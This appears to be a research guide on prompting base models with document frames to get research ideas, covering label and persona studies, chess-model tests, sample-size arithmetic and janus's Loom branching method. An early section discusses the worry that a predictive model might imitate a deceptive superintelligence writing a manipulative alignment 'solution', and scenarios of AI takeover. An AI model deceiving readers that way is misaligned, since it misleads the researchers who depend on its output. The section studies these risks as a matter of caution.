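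4. The simulated researchers don't have this problem, because their environment contains no takeover. But that is a counterfactual world, and a prompt can't create one. A prompt only selects among texts under the model's existing distribution, so getting a different world would mean changing the model's internals.

Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits. If the model's probabilities imply a 1-in-32 chance that things go well, the prompt has to supply five bits of selection, since $2^5 = 32$. A one-in-a-million chance requires about twenty bits, and at that level the good outcomes may be mostly freak events such as an asteroid strike, after which little research would be published. He concludes that this kind of imitation helps mainly when people are already close to solving the problem. He still calls it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas" and recommends trying it in an emergency, starting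 with dates in the near future.

A reader replied in the comments that this might depend only on how the model interprets the prompt. "A LessWrong post from a researcher in 2050" can introduce a science-fiction story, where the model should follow the conventions of fiction, or a real post, where it should extrapolate current trends. Nobody can set the interpretation directly, but the reader thought that enough prompting would get the model close to the right one.

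The response conceded part of this. LessWrong's posts cover a fairly wide range of dates, so a model could plausibly learn how they change over time and continue the trend. But if AI is going to take over our world, no prompt could get writing from a world where it isn't. All the training text comes from our world, including the stories about safer ones, so the model has no text from a safer world from which to learn the difference.

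So the reply succeeds on the part that matters to someone writing a document frame today. Better prompting can make a document read as research rather than fiction, and may even produce a modest extrapolation. Which world the text comes from is still unresolved, but a researcher who wants a suggestion for next month's experiment doesn't need it to come from a special one.

Another commenter questioned whether an unlikely world has to be strange. Any particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is very improbable, but no single day in it is odd. A prompt could describe weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favour strict regulation of AI win. This would make the simulated world safer without making the model's task much harder. The commenter acknowledged that such convenient weather might itself look like the work of a powerful AI. The idea depends on the added details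 reducing the probability of a hostile AI faster than they reduce the probability of the whole story.

A third comment proposed avoiding distant dates by having the simulated researcher wake up on the same morning again and again, with no memory but with a written record of all the earlier days' work. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so feeding outputs back in makes it less and less plausible that a human did the work. They prefer to run many separate short predictions, each fairly ordinary.

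### When the likeliest author is an AI

The main worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that a model will infer from high quality alone that an AI produced the work. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly had exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly had a computer playing. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of other kinds of work, so prompting for outstanding work also makes the model more likely to imitate an AI.

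Invented numbers show the effect. Suppose AI systems write 10 percent of the documents on a topic, and that 6 percent of theirs are strong compared with 1 percent of people's. Among the strong documents, the AI share is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.06}{0.10 \times 0.06 + 0.90 \times 0.01} = 0.40.$$

A future date raises the share further, because the model will presumably have learned that AI systems are writing more and getting better.

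Hubinger and colleagues had already found a small piece of evidence for this. They gave text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article that it attributed at the end to an AI writer. When they asked for the author before the article had any text, the model gave the name Sophia. Perhaps the article's style made an AI author more probable. But this was a tuned model, and its tuning may instead have made it more inclined to call itself an AI.

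They worry about extreme prompts, such as one that demands a complete solution to alignment within a year. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one that soon, so a model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive superintelligence having written the "solution" to manipulate its readers. The model's imitation could be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent itself. They compare it to a person trying their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, and nobody should take that person's advice.

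They consider many remedies, and these are the ones with a counterpart in ordinary use:

- Keep the date close. This leaves less time for powerful AI systems to appear, but it makes an impressive result even less likely to be human.
- Describe a world where AI has stalled, for example because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. No description can push the probability of an AI author below the probability, under the model, that a superintelligent AI already exists and is faking the evidence.
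- Predict the past. A model trained only on older text would assign little probability to an AI author. Asking a current model for an old document is less reliable, because it has also read what happened afterwards and may treat a contradiction as a sign of fiction.
- Ask for less. Requests for work that a capable person could have done don't require an inhuman author to explain them.

The argument about manipulation depends on a model that can predict the future in detail and work out what a superior deceiver would write. Like Wentworth's second and fourth steps, it's a reason to be careful with much stronger predictors, but not a good reason to worry about asking a downloaded base model for the next paragraph of a workshop paper. Wentworth's first step, the need to generalise beyond existing text, applies now.

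A milder version of the chess argument also applies now. Recent web text contains a lot of chatbot prose, and some of the strongest recent results in mathematics have had help from AI systems. A base model that has learned this may follow a high-quality label with polished chatbot prose, losing the variety that was the reason for using a base model. A date before 2022 may help if the research question needs nothing newer. It won't work for a question about reasoning models, since a 2019 paper wouldn't discuss them. For those questions, notes with a few idiosyncrasies probably imply a human author better than a more distinguished byline does.

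### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can test whether language models can produce ideas beyond their training data by using a model trained only on text from before some date. The research that followed is already known, so a prompt for a "future" paper has known good answers.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model in this literature, talkie, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, and comes in base and tuned versions. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at things invented after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also mention a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with data up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They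 give no results for these tests.

They do report a different test of how far talkie and smaller models like it can go beyond what they have read. They showed the models a few working programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones, though they slowly improved with scale. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is a real inference about inverse functions, but it stays close to the text in the prompt. A document frame can also set up this sort of step by putting all the pieces in the background section.

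Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie, in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of this rise may come from changes in writing and subject matter rather than missing knowledge, so the chart may not show how quickly a model's grasp of the future fades. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports that text about later years also became more surprising, relative to a modern model, to models of older text that did not have that cutoff. For one of them, a GPT-2 whose training data included the test work itself, the ratio of later to earlier surprise was 1.09.

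Leakage is the more serious problem for any claimed rediscovery. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, because modern documents with wrong dates, or old books with new introductions, can get past the filters. If talkie described a computing machine, someone would first have to rule out that the idea came from leaked modern text, such as a footnote. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, where a correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak. The check works only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, because a model that fails every question also shows no sign of a leak.

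Some also argue that no such model will make a discovery like Einstein's. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, accepts that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but argues that they have no mechanism for abduction, which means coming up with a new hypothesis to explain something. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had so little data to go on. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. A date-limited model is an obvious candidate for this test, but a failure by a model of talkie's size would be little evidence about larger ones.

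Smaller discoveries have been easier to study. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a target in a test set from after the model's knowledge cutoff. So models can get some later results right, in a format they were trained on. The researchers varied the training data but didn't test document frames.

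Their theory says something about frames all the same. It starts with statements that the training data makes plausible without settling, which they call the frontier. If every frontier statement has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, then

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{expected true output on the frontier}}{\text{expected false output on the frontier}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

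With $\alpha$ at 5 percent and $\beta$ at 20 percent, a model produces between one discovery per nineteen falsehoods and one per four. A label that moves more of the output onto the frontier therefore produces more discoveries and more falsehoods. The label might favour the more probable candidates, but those are usually less surprising.

In this theory, how much a model can discover depends on the monofact rate, the number of statements that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents. Many one-off statements suggest that many true ones are still missing, much as a birdwatcher who has seen most species only once should expect to see new ones. For a well-calibrated model and a large training set, the probability of writing a discovery is at most about $\beta$ times this rate. If the rate is 10 percent and $\beta$ is 20 percent, the limit is about 2 percent.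 The bound applies to text written without a prompt, so a good frame could exceed it on a particular topic. In the experiments, data with a higher monofact rate consistently led to more discoveries, and greater diversity in the data didn't explain the difference.

Current AI agents also seem to do worse on papers published after their models' training data ends, according to *InquiTree* (2026), a benchmark built from research papers. The benchmark used 30 papers and had to estimate some of the cutoff dates, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *InquiTree* also concludes that current models can't yet drive scientific discovery independently. That may be too strong for mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that, while they were working on their paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. As far as their account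 goes, that result didn't come from putting a future date in a prompt.

The safest date for a document frame is shortly after the newest finding in its background section, because that date fits the rest of the page and a real author could have written the next paragraph then. Anyone who suspects that a later date helps can run the same frame with both dates and compare the ideas without knowing which date produced which.

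## What tests of framing have found, and how to run one

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether document frames improve the research ideas a base model writes. In such a test, researchers would give one base model the same problem in different frames, then have people judge the ideas without knowing which frame produced each one. Practitioners describe using frames but don't report comparing them this way.

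Several kinds of study come near it. Starting with the closest, they are:

- Tests of base models with a source or quality label in the prompt. The models are the right kind and a label is one part of a frame, but the tasks are quizzes and very short continuations.
- Tests of chess models with players' ratings in the prompt. These models also learn to continue human records, and chess makes quality easy to measure, but a move is much simpler than an idea.
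- Studies that reword a request for research ideas. The task is right, but the requests are instructions of the kind people write for tuned models.
- Studies of persona prompts, which tell a tuned model to act as an expert. These have the most data on framing, but both the models and the tasks are different.

### Source and quality labels

Developers can put each web page's address in front of its text during pretraining, so that the model learns what to expect from different sites. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained one base model with 1.6 billion parameters this way and another on the same collection of web text without addresses. They tested both models on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with and without the address of a suitable website in the prompt. Some of the sites were invented, such as a quiz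 site for factual questions.

The address raised the address-trained model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 percent but barely changed the ordinary model's, which went from 55.7 to 55.8. Most base models that researchers can download are presumably ordinary ones.

The prompts in this test also contained five worked examples, which already indicate what kind of document the model is continuing. When Gao and colleagues left the examples out, the address mattered more. On a set of common-sense questions, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7 percent with no address, 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. So a header probably matters most when the prompt contains little else, and much less in a document frame with three paragraphs of background.

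A label can also change the tone of a text without making it more accurate. Adding Wikipedia's address made the output of both models less toxic, including the ordinary model, whose accuracy had hardly changed. Naming a prestigious venue might similarly make a base model write more soberly without improving its ideas.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on documents labeled with a classifier's score for educational value, from 0 to 5. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to the prompt raised the model's average on nine benchmarks from 46.6 to 47.0 percent. A model trained without the scores averaged 46.7 percent with no label in the prompt, so training on the scores and then asking for the top one gave almost no advantage.

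They also had GPT-4o rate 64-token continuations out of ten, for 50 prompts on history and 50 on health. The quality label raised the score-trained model's average from 5.36 to 5.67 on history and left it at 8.20 on health. The results include three averages for the ordinary model on history with no label, apparently under the same condition: 4.88, 5.19 and 5.52. This spread gives a rough idea of the noise and is about twice the label's effect on history.

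Fan and colleagues got larger improvements by exaggerating the label. If $\ell$ is the label, $y_t$ the next token and $y_{<t}$ the text so far, they sampled from

$$p_\gamma(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \ell)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})} \right)^{\gamma}.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives an ordinary labelled prompt, and higher values further favour whatever the label makes more likely. At 1.5, the score-trained model reached 6.45 on history and 8.69 on health. The ordinary model also improved on history but got slightly worse on health. Anyone who runs a base model on their own hardware could try this with a document frame by computing the probabilities with and without the header. Too high a setting distorts the content. With a fashion-blog label and $\gamma$ at 2, one model's output attributed Julius Caesar's assassination to "his taste in makeup".

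Training on labels can also make a model worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports this effect in experiments with artificial grammars, though with longer prompts the label-trained models did about as well as ordinary ones. *Steerable by Design* (2026) proposes feeding labels to the model through a separate input, so that a few sentences in the style of a Reddit post couldn't override them, as they can in an ordinary base model.

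### Chess ratings and chess commentary

Records of online chess games usually include the players' Elo ratings, where higher means stronger. A high rating in the prompt is therefore a bit like a respected author's name at the top of a paper.

*ChessGPT* (2023) describes a base model with about 3 billion parameters, trained on chess games and writing about chess. The study prompted it for moves at different player ratings and scored them by how often such moves had led to wins, with random play at about 50. The model scored 59.4 when the prompt gave a rating of 700 to 1,000, and 59.8 when it gave 2,700 to 3,000. The margin of error was 1.0, so the rating made no detectable difference. The paper suggests the model may have learned to play like an average of all players. If so, a base model can largely ignore a header even when it carries real information about what follows.

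Changing the end of the prompt had a much larger effect. For some tasks the researchers added an opening curly bracket, which in annotated games marks the start of a comment. For another, they added a sentence saying that one side could now checkmate in one move. These are the percentages of correct answers from the base model and from a version tuned for conversation:

| Task | Text added at the end | Base, without | Base, with | Tuned, without | Tuned, with |
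|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the checkmate | Sentence saying there is one | 26.5 | 71.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Judge who is ahead | Opening bracket | 43.1 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Pick the right comment | Opening bracket | 33.2 | 38.8 | 35.7 | 34.7 |

The base model improved on all three tasks, while the tuned one hardly changed. The bracket did not help LLaMA, a general base model without the chess training, whose score at judging who was ahead fell from 33.2 to 26.9 percent. So this kind of cue seems to work only if the model has read many similar documents. The checkmate sentence also reveals that a mate exists, so a player will look for one. A frame that tells the model a solution exists may similarly help by showing it what to look for, but for an open research problem the claim may be false.

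Ratings work better when developers build them into the training. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million games. Each game began with two tokens, one for each player's rating. Each token was a blend of a "weak" token standing for 500 and a "strong" one standing for 3,000, so a rating of 1,750 was an equal mixture. In 7,483 games against people, the best version came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' strength on average.

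That version also searched ahead through possible moves, and it searched longer in positions where a person would stop to think. Versions without search matched their opponents much less well. Presumably a grandmaster's rating can steer the model toward a grandmaster's moves but can't supply all the calculation behind them.

Written prompts can do the same job after suitable training. For *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) attached a text encoder to an existing chess network and trained the combination on human games paired with written descriptions. They report that its play changes smoothly with the rating named in the prompt, but they mainly measured agreement with human moves, not playing strength. Nobody has trained the usual downloadable base models on research papers paired with reliable ratings of their ideas, so the flat result from *ChessGPT* is probably a better guide to the effect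 of putting an author's name in a document frame.

### Rewording a request for ideas

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) comes closest in subject. Models received the titles and abstracts of related papers and were asked to find gaps and propose an idea. Many of the ideas connected existing lines of work, which the wording of the request might have encouraged. More neutral wording changed the mix of idea types somewhat, but the models still favored connecting existing work.

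The neutral version printed in the paper still includes instructions to identify gaps and propose one coherent idea, so it was a mild change, and a document frame changes far more of the text. But the result suggests that some patterns in a model's ideas will survive small edits to the prompt. It also suggests that a shift in the kind of idea is easier to produce than to interpret, because the new ideas may be no better.

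### Expert personas on tuned models

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine tuned models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It compared prompts with no persona, prompts telling the model it was an expert in the subject, and prompts with an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour.

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with no significant losses when another model chose an expert to suit each question. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22 percent of tasks when given a niche specialist persona, and improved on half as many. The average effects were small, with each step towards a narrower specialism, such as from mathematics to real analysis, raising performance by about 0.8 percentage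 points.

Personas with irrelevant details, such as a name or colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. This figure compares the worst of several such personas with no persona, and the worst of twelve names will look bad even if the differences between them are random. But irrelevant details also lowered performance on average, so chance doesn't explain the whole drop. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used only tasks with checkable answers, and they leave open-ended work such as research ideation to future studies.

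Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, present a system called PRISM, which learns when a persona is worth using. Their "base model" is a tuned model with its default settings and no persona, so their results don't cover base models in the usual sense. They measured quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories that another model marks out of ten, and knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For the three ordinary tuned models in their main comparison, the results were:

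| Model | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, expert | Categories improved | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 5 of 8 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 4 of 8 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 0 of 8 | 59.8% | 58.4% |

The paper's headline finding of gains in five of eight categories therefore applies to Qwen, not to tuned models in general. Each category has only ten questions, and several of the gains are smaller than the scores' margins of error. For example, Qwen's reasoning score rose from 7.30 to 7.70, but each score has a margin of nearly half a point.

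The losses on MMLU are more consistent. In a separate comparison of persona lengths, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent to 68.0 with a persona of about five words and to 66.3 with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. Llama's large drop probably has another cause as well. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, which is worse than guessing among four answers, so the persona may have disrupted how it chose an answer letter.

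Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to reason at length from another model's examples. Any persona, relevant or not, tended to improve these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt. Without the irrelevant personas for comparison, the improvement could easily have looked like an effect of expertise.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, studied open-ended answers, which are closer to research ideas. GPT-4o mini, a tuned model, answered 1,140 questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from one to five without being told which prompt had produced them. With the best method of choosing a role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.638 to 3.923 and the score for clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550. The overall average fell only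 slightly, from 4.390 to 4.382.

The roles helped a little on requests for advice but hurt on requests for an explanation, where the average fell from 4.435 to 4.319. Answers with a role were longer and contained more technical terms and caveats. A model judge may score these features as depth, so the rise doesn't show that the answers contained more expert thinking. Accuracy fell slightly, from 4.054 to 4.005.

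### Why the persona results may not carry over

Tuned models are trained to follow instructions such as persona prompts. To a base model, "You are an expert in biology" is a sentence in a document, perhaps most likely a chatbot's settings file. Hu and colleagues found that models with more training on such instructions generally reacted more strongly to personas, for better and for worse, so extending the results to a model with no such training is risky.

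Another difference is that a tuned model already writes as a competent assistant without a persona, so an expert role may have little left to improve. A base model has no such default, so a frame could make much more difference. The chess results fit this, since without the extra sentence the tuned model was already good at finding checkmates and the base model was bad at it.

The measurements differ too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated one answer per question at temperature zero and checked whether it was right. In a search for ideas, only the best continuations matter, as with the base model's poems, so a frame that lowers average quality could still be worth using.

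Sensitivity to irrelevant details probably carries over. An invented author's name could change a base model's ideas in ways the researcher didn't intend, and anyone comparing frames has to allow for this.

### Running a fair comparison

The simplest comparison keeps the problem, the background and the final half-sentence the same and varies one element. To test whether a mark of quality helps, a researcher could use these constructed headers on the same paper:

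> Workshop on Evaluating Reasoning Models, October 2026. Best Paper Award.

> Workshop on Evaluating Reasoning Models, October 2026. Poster, Hall Two.

The lines are about equally long, so length can't explain a difference. A version with no comment after the date can also help show whether the award helps or the poster hurts.

A wrong label is another good control. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess model that follows written descriptions of style, compares how well the model predicts a game's moves with the right description, with another game's description and with none. A researcher can run a similar quick test before anyone rates an idea. The test uses real papers that the model wasn't trained on, and measures the probability the model gives to each paper's main proposal under the paper's own header and under another paper's header. If the right header doesn't raise the probability,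 the model probably isn't using it. If it does, the model is using the header, but its ideas may not be any better.

The full comparison could then go like this:

1. Decide what counts as a hit before drawing any samples. For instance, a hit might need at least 4 out of 5 for soundness and usefulness, and at least 3 for novelty.
2. Draw the same number of continuations from each frame, with the same model, temperature and maximum length. Start every one afresh from the original prompt.
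3. Put each idea into a common format without adding to it, and remove the header, any invented results and anything else that could reveal the frame. A continuation with no idea in it stays in the count as a miss.
4. Mix the ideas from both frames in random order and give them to people who know the field but not which frame produced which idea. Since people often disagree about ideas, at least two should rate each one.
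5. Rate novelty, soundness and usefulness separately, with a written definition of each. Then compare the hit rates.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a large comparison of human and model ideas, is a good source for the third and fifth steps. Its human and model participants all received the same instructions, topic description, template and example, and reviewers used a form that defined every criterion. One of the researchers checked each human proposal to make sure its original content was intact. A tuned model can do the reformatting, but without a similar check, the model might repair ideas from one frame more than those from the other.

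Each quality needs its own rating because a frame can improve one while worsening another. Xiao and colleagues would have found almost no effect if they had looked only at the overall average. A future-paper frame might make research ideas more novel but less sound, and a researcher with a good way of catching errors might gladly accept that.

One pair of headers on one problem can't support a general claim. The award might help with this problem but hurt with another, or the words "Hall Two" might suggest something unhelpful. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) addresses part of this limitation. It draws several ideas from the same model for each fixed set of background papers, which shows how much the ideas differ by chance, then compares groups of ideas from different sets of papers and from different models. A test of frames could do the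 same with several problems and several wordings of each frame.

Comparing a prompt written as a paper with one written as a page of notes can show a researcher which to use, as long as both contain the same facts about the problem. It won't show whether the date, the style or the order of the argument made the difference, because many things change at once.

### How many continuations it takes

Suppose 5 percent of the continuations from one frame are hits, and 10 percent from another. Doubling the hit rate would halve the reading needed for each good idea, so this is a difference worth finding. For true hit rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, the number of continuations needed from each frame is about

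$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference when none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it's real. With 5 and 10 percent, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.3725 + 0.84 \times 0.3708)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 435.$$

The two frames together need 870 continuations. At three minutes each, one rater would spend more than 43 hours on them, and two raters would spend 87 hours between them. Larger differences are much cheaper to detect:

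| Hit rate, first frame | Hit rate, second frame | Continuations needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |

These numbers assume independent samples. Continuations that share a generated first paragraph tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For groups of $m$ continuations with a within-group correlation of $\rho$ between hits, the required sample size grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, 435 becomes 957.

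Comparing average ratings takes fewer samples than comparing hit rates. About 63 continuations per frame are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. But the average may depend mostly on how many continuations are hopeless, which matters little to a researcher who can discard those in seconds.

A small trial can show that a frame fails to produce ideas, but it can't reliably rank two frames that do produce them. If somebody draws 20 continuations from each frame, and the true hit rates are 5 and 10 percent, the worse frame will produce at least as many hits as the better one about 39 percent of the time.

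A few impressive outputs are even weaker evidence, because people choose which ones to show. If 5 percent of a frame's continuations contain a good idea, a set of 50 will include at least one 92 percent of the time. At 10 percent, it will do so more than 99 percent of the time. Learning that someone got a good idea from 50 continuations therefore raises the odds that they used the better frame by a factor of only about 1.08. Readers can't calculate even that if they aren't told how many continuations were drawn.

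Few people will rate 870 continuations before starting a project, but they can collect the same evidence over several projects. In each one, a researcher could draw 90 continuations from each of two frames, rate them blind and keep the tallies. Five projects would give 450 ratings per frame and show whether one frame did better on most projects or led only because of one. The researcher should fix the number of projects in advance, because stopping as soon as one frame leads makes a false result more likely.

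## Drawing many continuations and choosing among them

To compare two frames fairly, a researcher has to start every continuation afresh from the same prompt. When looking for ideas, it makes more sense to build on the best continuation so far. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes doing this with base models and calls it "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling means drawing many continuations and keeping only those that pass a test, which in this case is janus's own judgement. The procedure is:

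1. Draw continuations from one point until one of them is good enough. In some situations this takes janus fewer than five on average, and in others it can take a hundred or more.
2. Choose one and decide where to branch next, usually no more than a paragraph further on.
3. Edit lightly if necessary, for example by adding half a sentence.
4. Draw again from the new end of the text.

Here is a constructed example, using the expert's notes about whether written reasoning determines a model's answer. The notes broke off at "You'd have to", and three of eight continuations might be:

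> catch them deciding, before the reasons start. No idea how.

> ask them on two different days and see if the reasons change while the answer stays put.

> make it cost them something to write a bad reason. Got as far as the bakery and gave up.

The researcher keeps the second and adds "With a model that just means". One of the next batch reads:

If you run the question forty times and get the same answer each time, but the arguments for it have nothing in common, most of those arguments can't be what produced it.

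This idea is testable, but it has a flaw, because a theorem can have five sound proofs and any of them could have led to it. The researcher might type "But a theorem can have five good proofs, so" and draw eight more continuations.

Choosing among continuations has an advantage over rewriting the prompt, because it adds nothing to the document that could look out of place. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a collection of LessWrong comments, janus explains that anyone steering a base model through its prompt has to use things that belong in the document, such as a remark by a character.

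It also reveals less about the user. When janus gave GPT-4's base model a comment by Gwern Branwen, the model assigned a probability of about 92 percent to his being the author. For a comment by another user, Beth Barnes, the figure was 6 percent. Branwen is an easy case because he has written more than 11,000 comments on the site, but such a model can presumably infer something about anyone from a few sentences of their prose.

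### Loom

janus started in 2020 with AI Dungeon, which had a retry button and a wait of about 15 seconds. The first output was usually far worse than what the model could produce in several attempts, and often more than one was worth continuing. At first janus saved the alternatives in linked documents. Later, janus wrote a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once.

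After that, the writing improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model, though it hadn't. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how badly a reader could misjudge a model from selected text alone.

janus built Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3. The program, whose public code is socketteer's *loom*, stores a text as a tree in which each passage is a node and the continuations drawn from it are its children. The user picks a node, asks for some number of children, reads them and moves to one. The program can show the path so far as continuous text. The user can also bookmark a node, save an edited version beside the original, or replace a token with one the model might have chosen instead.

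*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) presented this kind of interface as a tool for writing branching fiction with GPT-3. Similar tools now exist for newer models. One of them, *textile*, can draw from Claude, Gemini, Llama and others through OpenRouter. Many of the models on OpenRouter are tuned, so their branches may contain few distinct ideas.

janus's largest tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300. Someone who read only that branch would see about 3 percent of the model's output.

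### What janus got out of it

janus credits the method with new framings and concepts for alignment research, some of which went into *Simulators*. The method also produced proposals for using feedback from people or AI systems to align a model. GPT-3 was good at describing fairly coherent proposals with many parts, in the style of Paul Christiano, and at naming the abstractions in them. janus doesn't report test results for any of these proposals.

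Despite these results, janus judged that GPT-3 had given little direct help. janus attributes this partly to the base GPT-3 models, which weren't quite good enough for technical work such as formalising an idea, and partly to the difficulty of contributing to alignment research at all. janus had also used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months.

Janus learned from hours of daily use that models reason better when they write out the steps, and wrote about this in 2020, two years before most people recognised it. The same experience made it easier to notice odd behaviour such as mode collapse. But these benefits come from studying language models, so a researcher who uses a base model to get ideas about, say, protein folding shouldn't expect them.

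janus's later impressions of GPT-4's base model are more favourable. Often all four of four branches were technically correct and insightful, so choosing was mostly a matter of direction. The model was also harder to steer. If it had concluded something from the prompt, janus often couldn't change its course by selecting branches or adding contrary evidence. Branwen suggested that a model trained on more and better text draws firmer conclusions from small details. If he is right, a researcher whose strong base model keeps going the wrong way should fix the frame before drawing another fifty continuations. These are impressions too, with no counts behind them.

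### Settings

People who worked this way at AI Safety Camp in 2023, mostly with code-davinci-002, settled on some rules of thumb. Temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1 worked best. Above 1.5 the output was usually gibberish, and low temperatures seemed to make it repetitive. They drew five to ten continuations at each point near the start, to get as much variety as possible, and fewer than three once they were a few levels further down. If a promising thread got stuck in dull text, they raised the temperature or drew more continuations.

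Short continuations gave more control, but the service had to process the whole prompt again for every request, so many short continuations cost more than a few long ones. Prompt caching reduces this cost where a service offers it.

*First Cloth* (2026), a page about a branching tool called coloom, shows how much a single token can matter. After the prompt "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," GPT-4's base model gave "working" a 15 percent chance of being the next word and "as" a 2 percent chance. The continuation that began with "working" turned into a romance, and the one that began with "as" turned into a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the odds of "working" over "as" from about 7 to 1 to about 45 to 1, so a user would seldom see the second story.

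Advice this specific is hard to find for newer base models, and most of the evidence concerns answering questions. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found that a lower temperature raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on competition maths from 49.8 to 62.8 percent. On general requests such as film reviews, where another model judged the answers, its score fell from 7.05 to 5.29. Lowering the temperature improved both scores for a related model trained for maths. For generating ideas, a temperature near 1 is a reasonable start, and ten continuations are enough to see whether the text is becoming incoherent or repetitive.

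### What selection buys

If the quality of continuations follows a normal distribution, the best of $N$ independent continuations is on average $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean. The value of $m_N$ is 1.54 for ten continuations and 2.51 for a hundred.

A researcher gets the full benefit only by always recognising the best one. If the researcher's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, and both are normally distributed, a continuation that scores $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The expected quality of the one with the highest score is therefore

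$$E[\text{quality of the chosen one}] = \rho\, m_N.$$

The table gives the average gain in standard deviations for three judges.

| Continuations drawn | Perfect judge | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

For the weakest judge, with a correlation of 0.3, reading 100 continuations instead of 10 adds only 0.29 standard deviations. Doubling the judge's accuracy adds 0.46 with the same 10 continuations. The weakest judge would have to read more than 500 to match that result.

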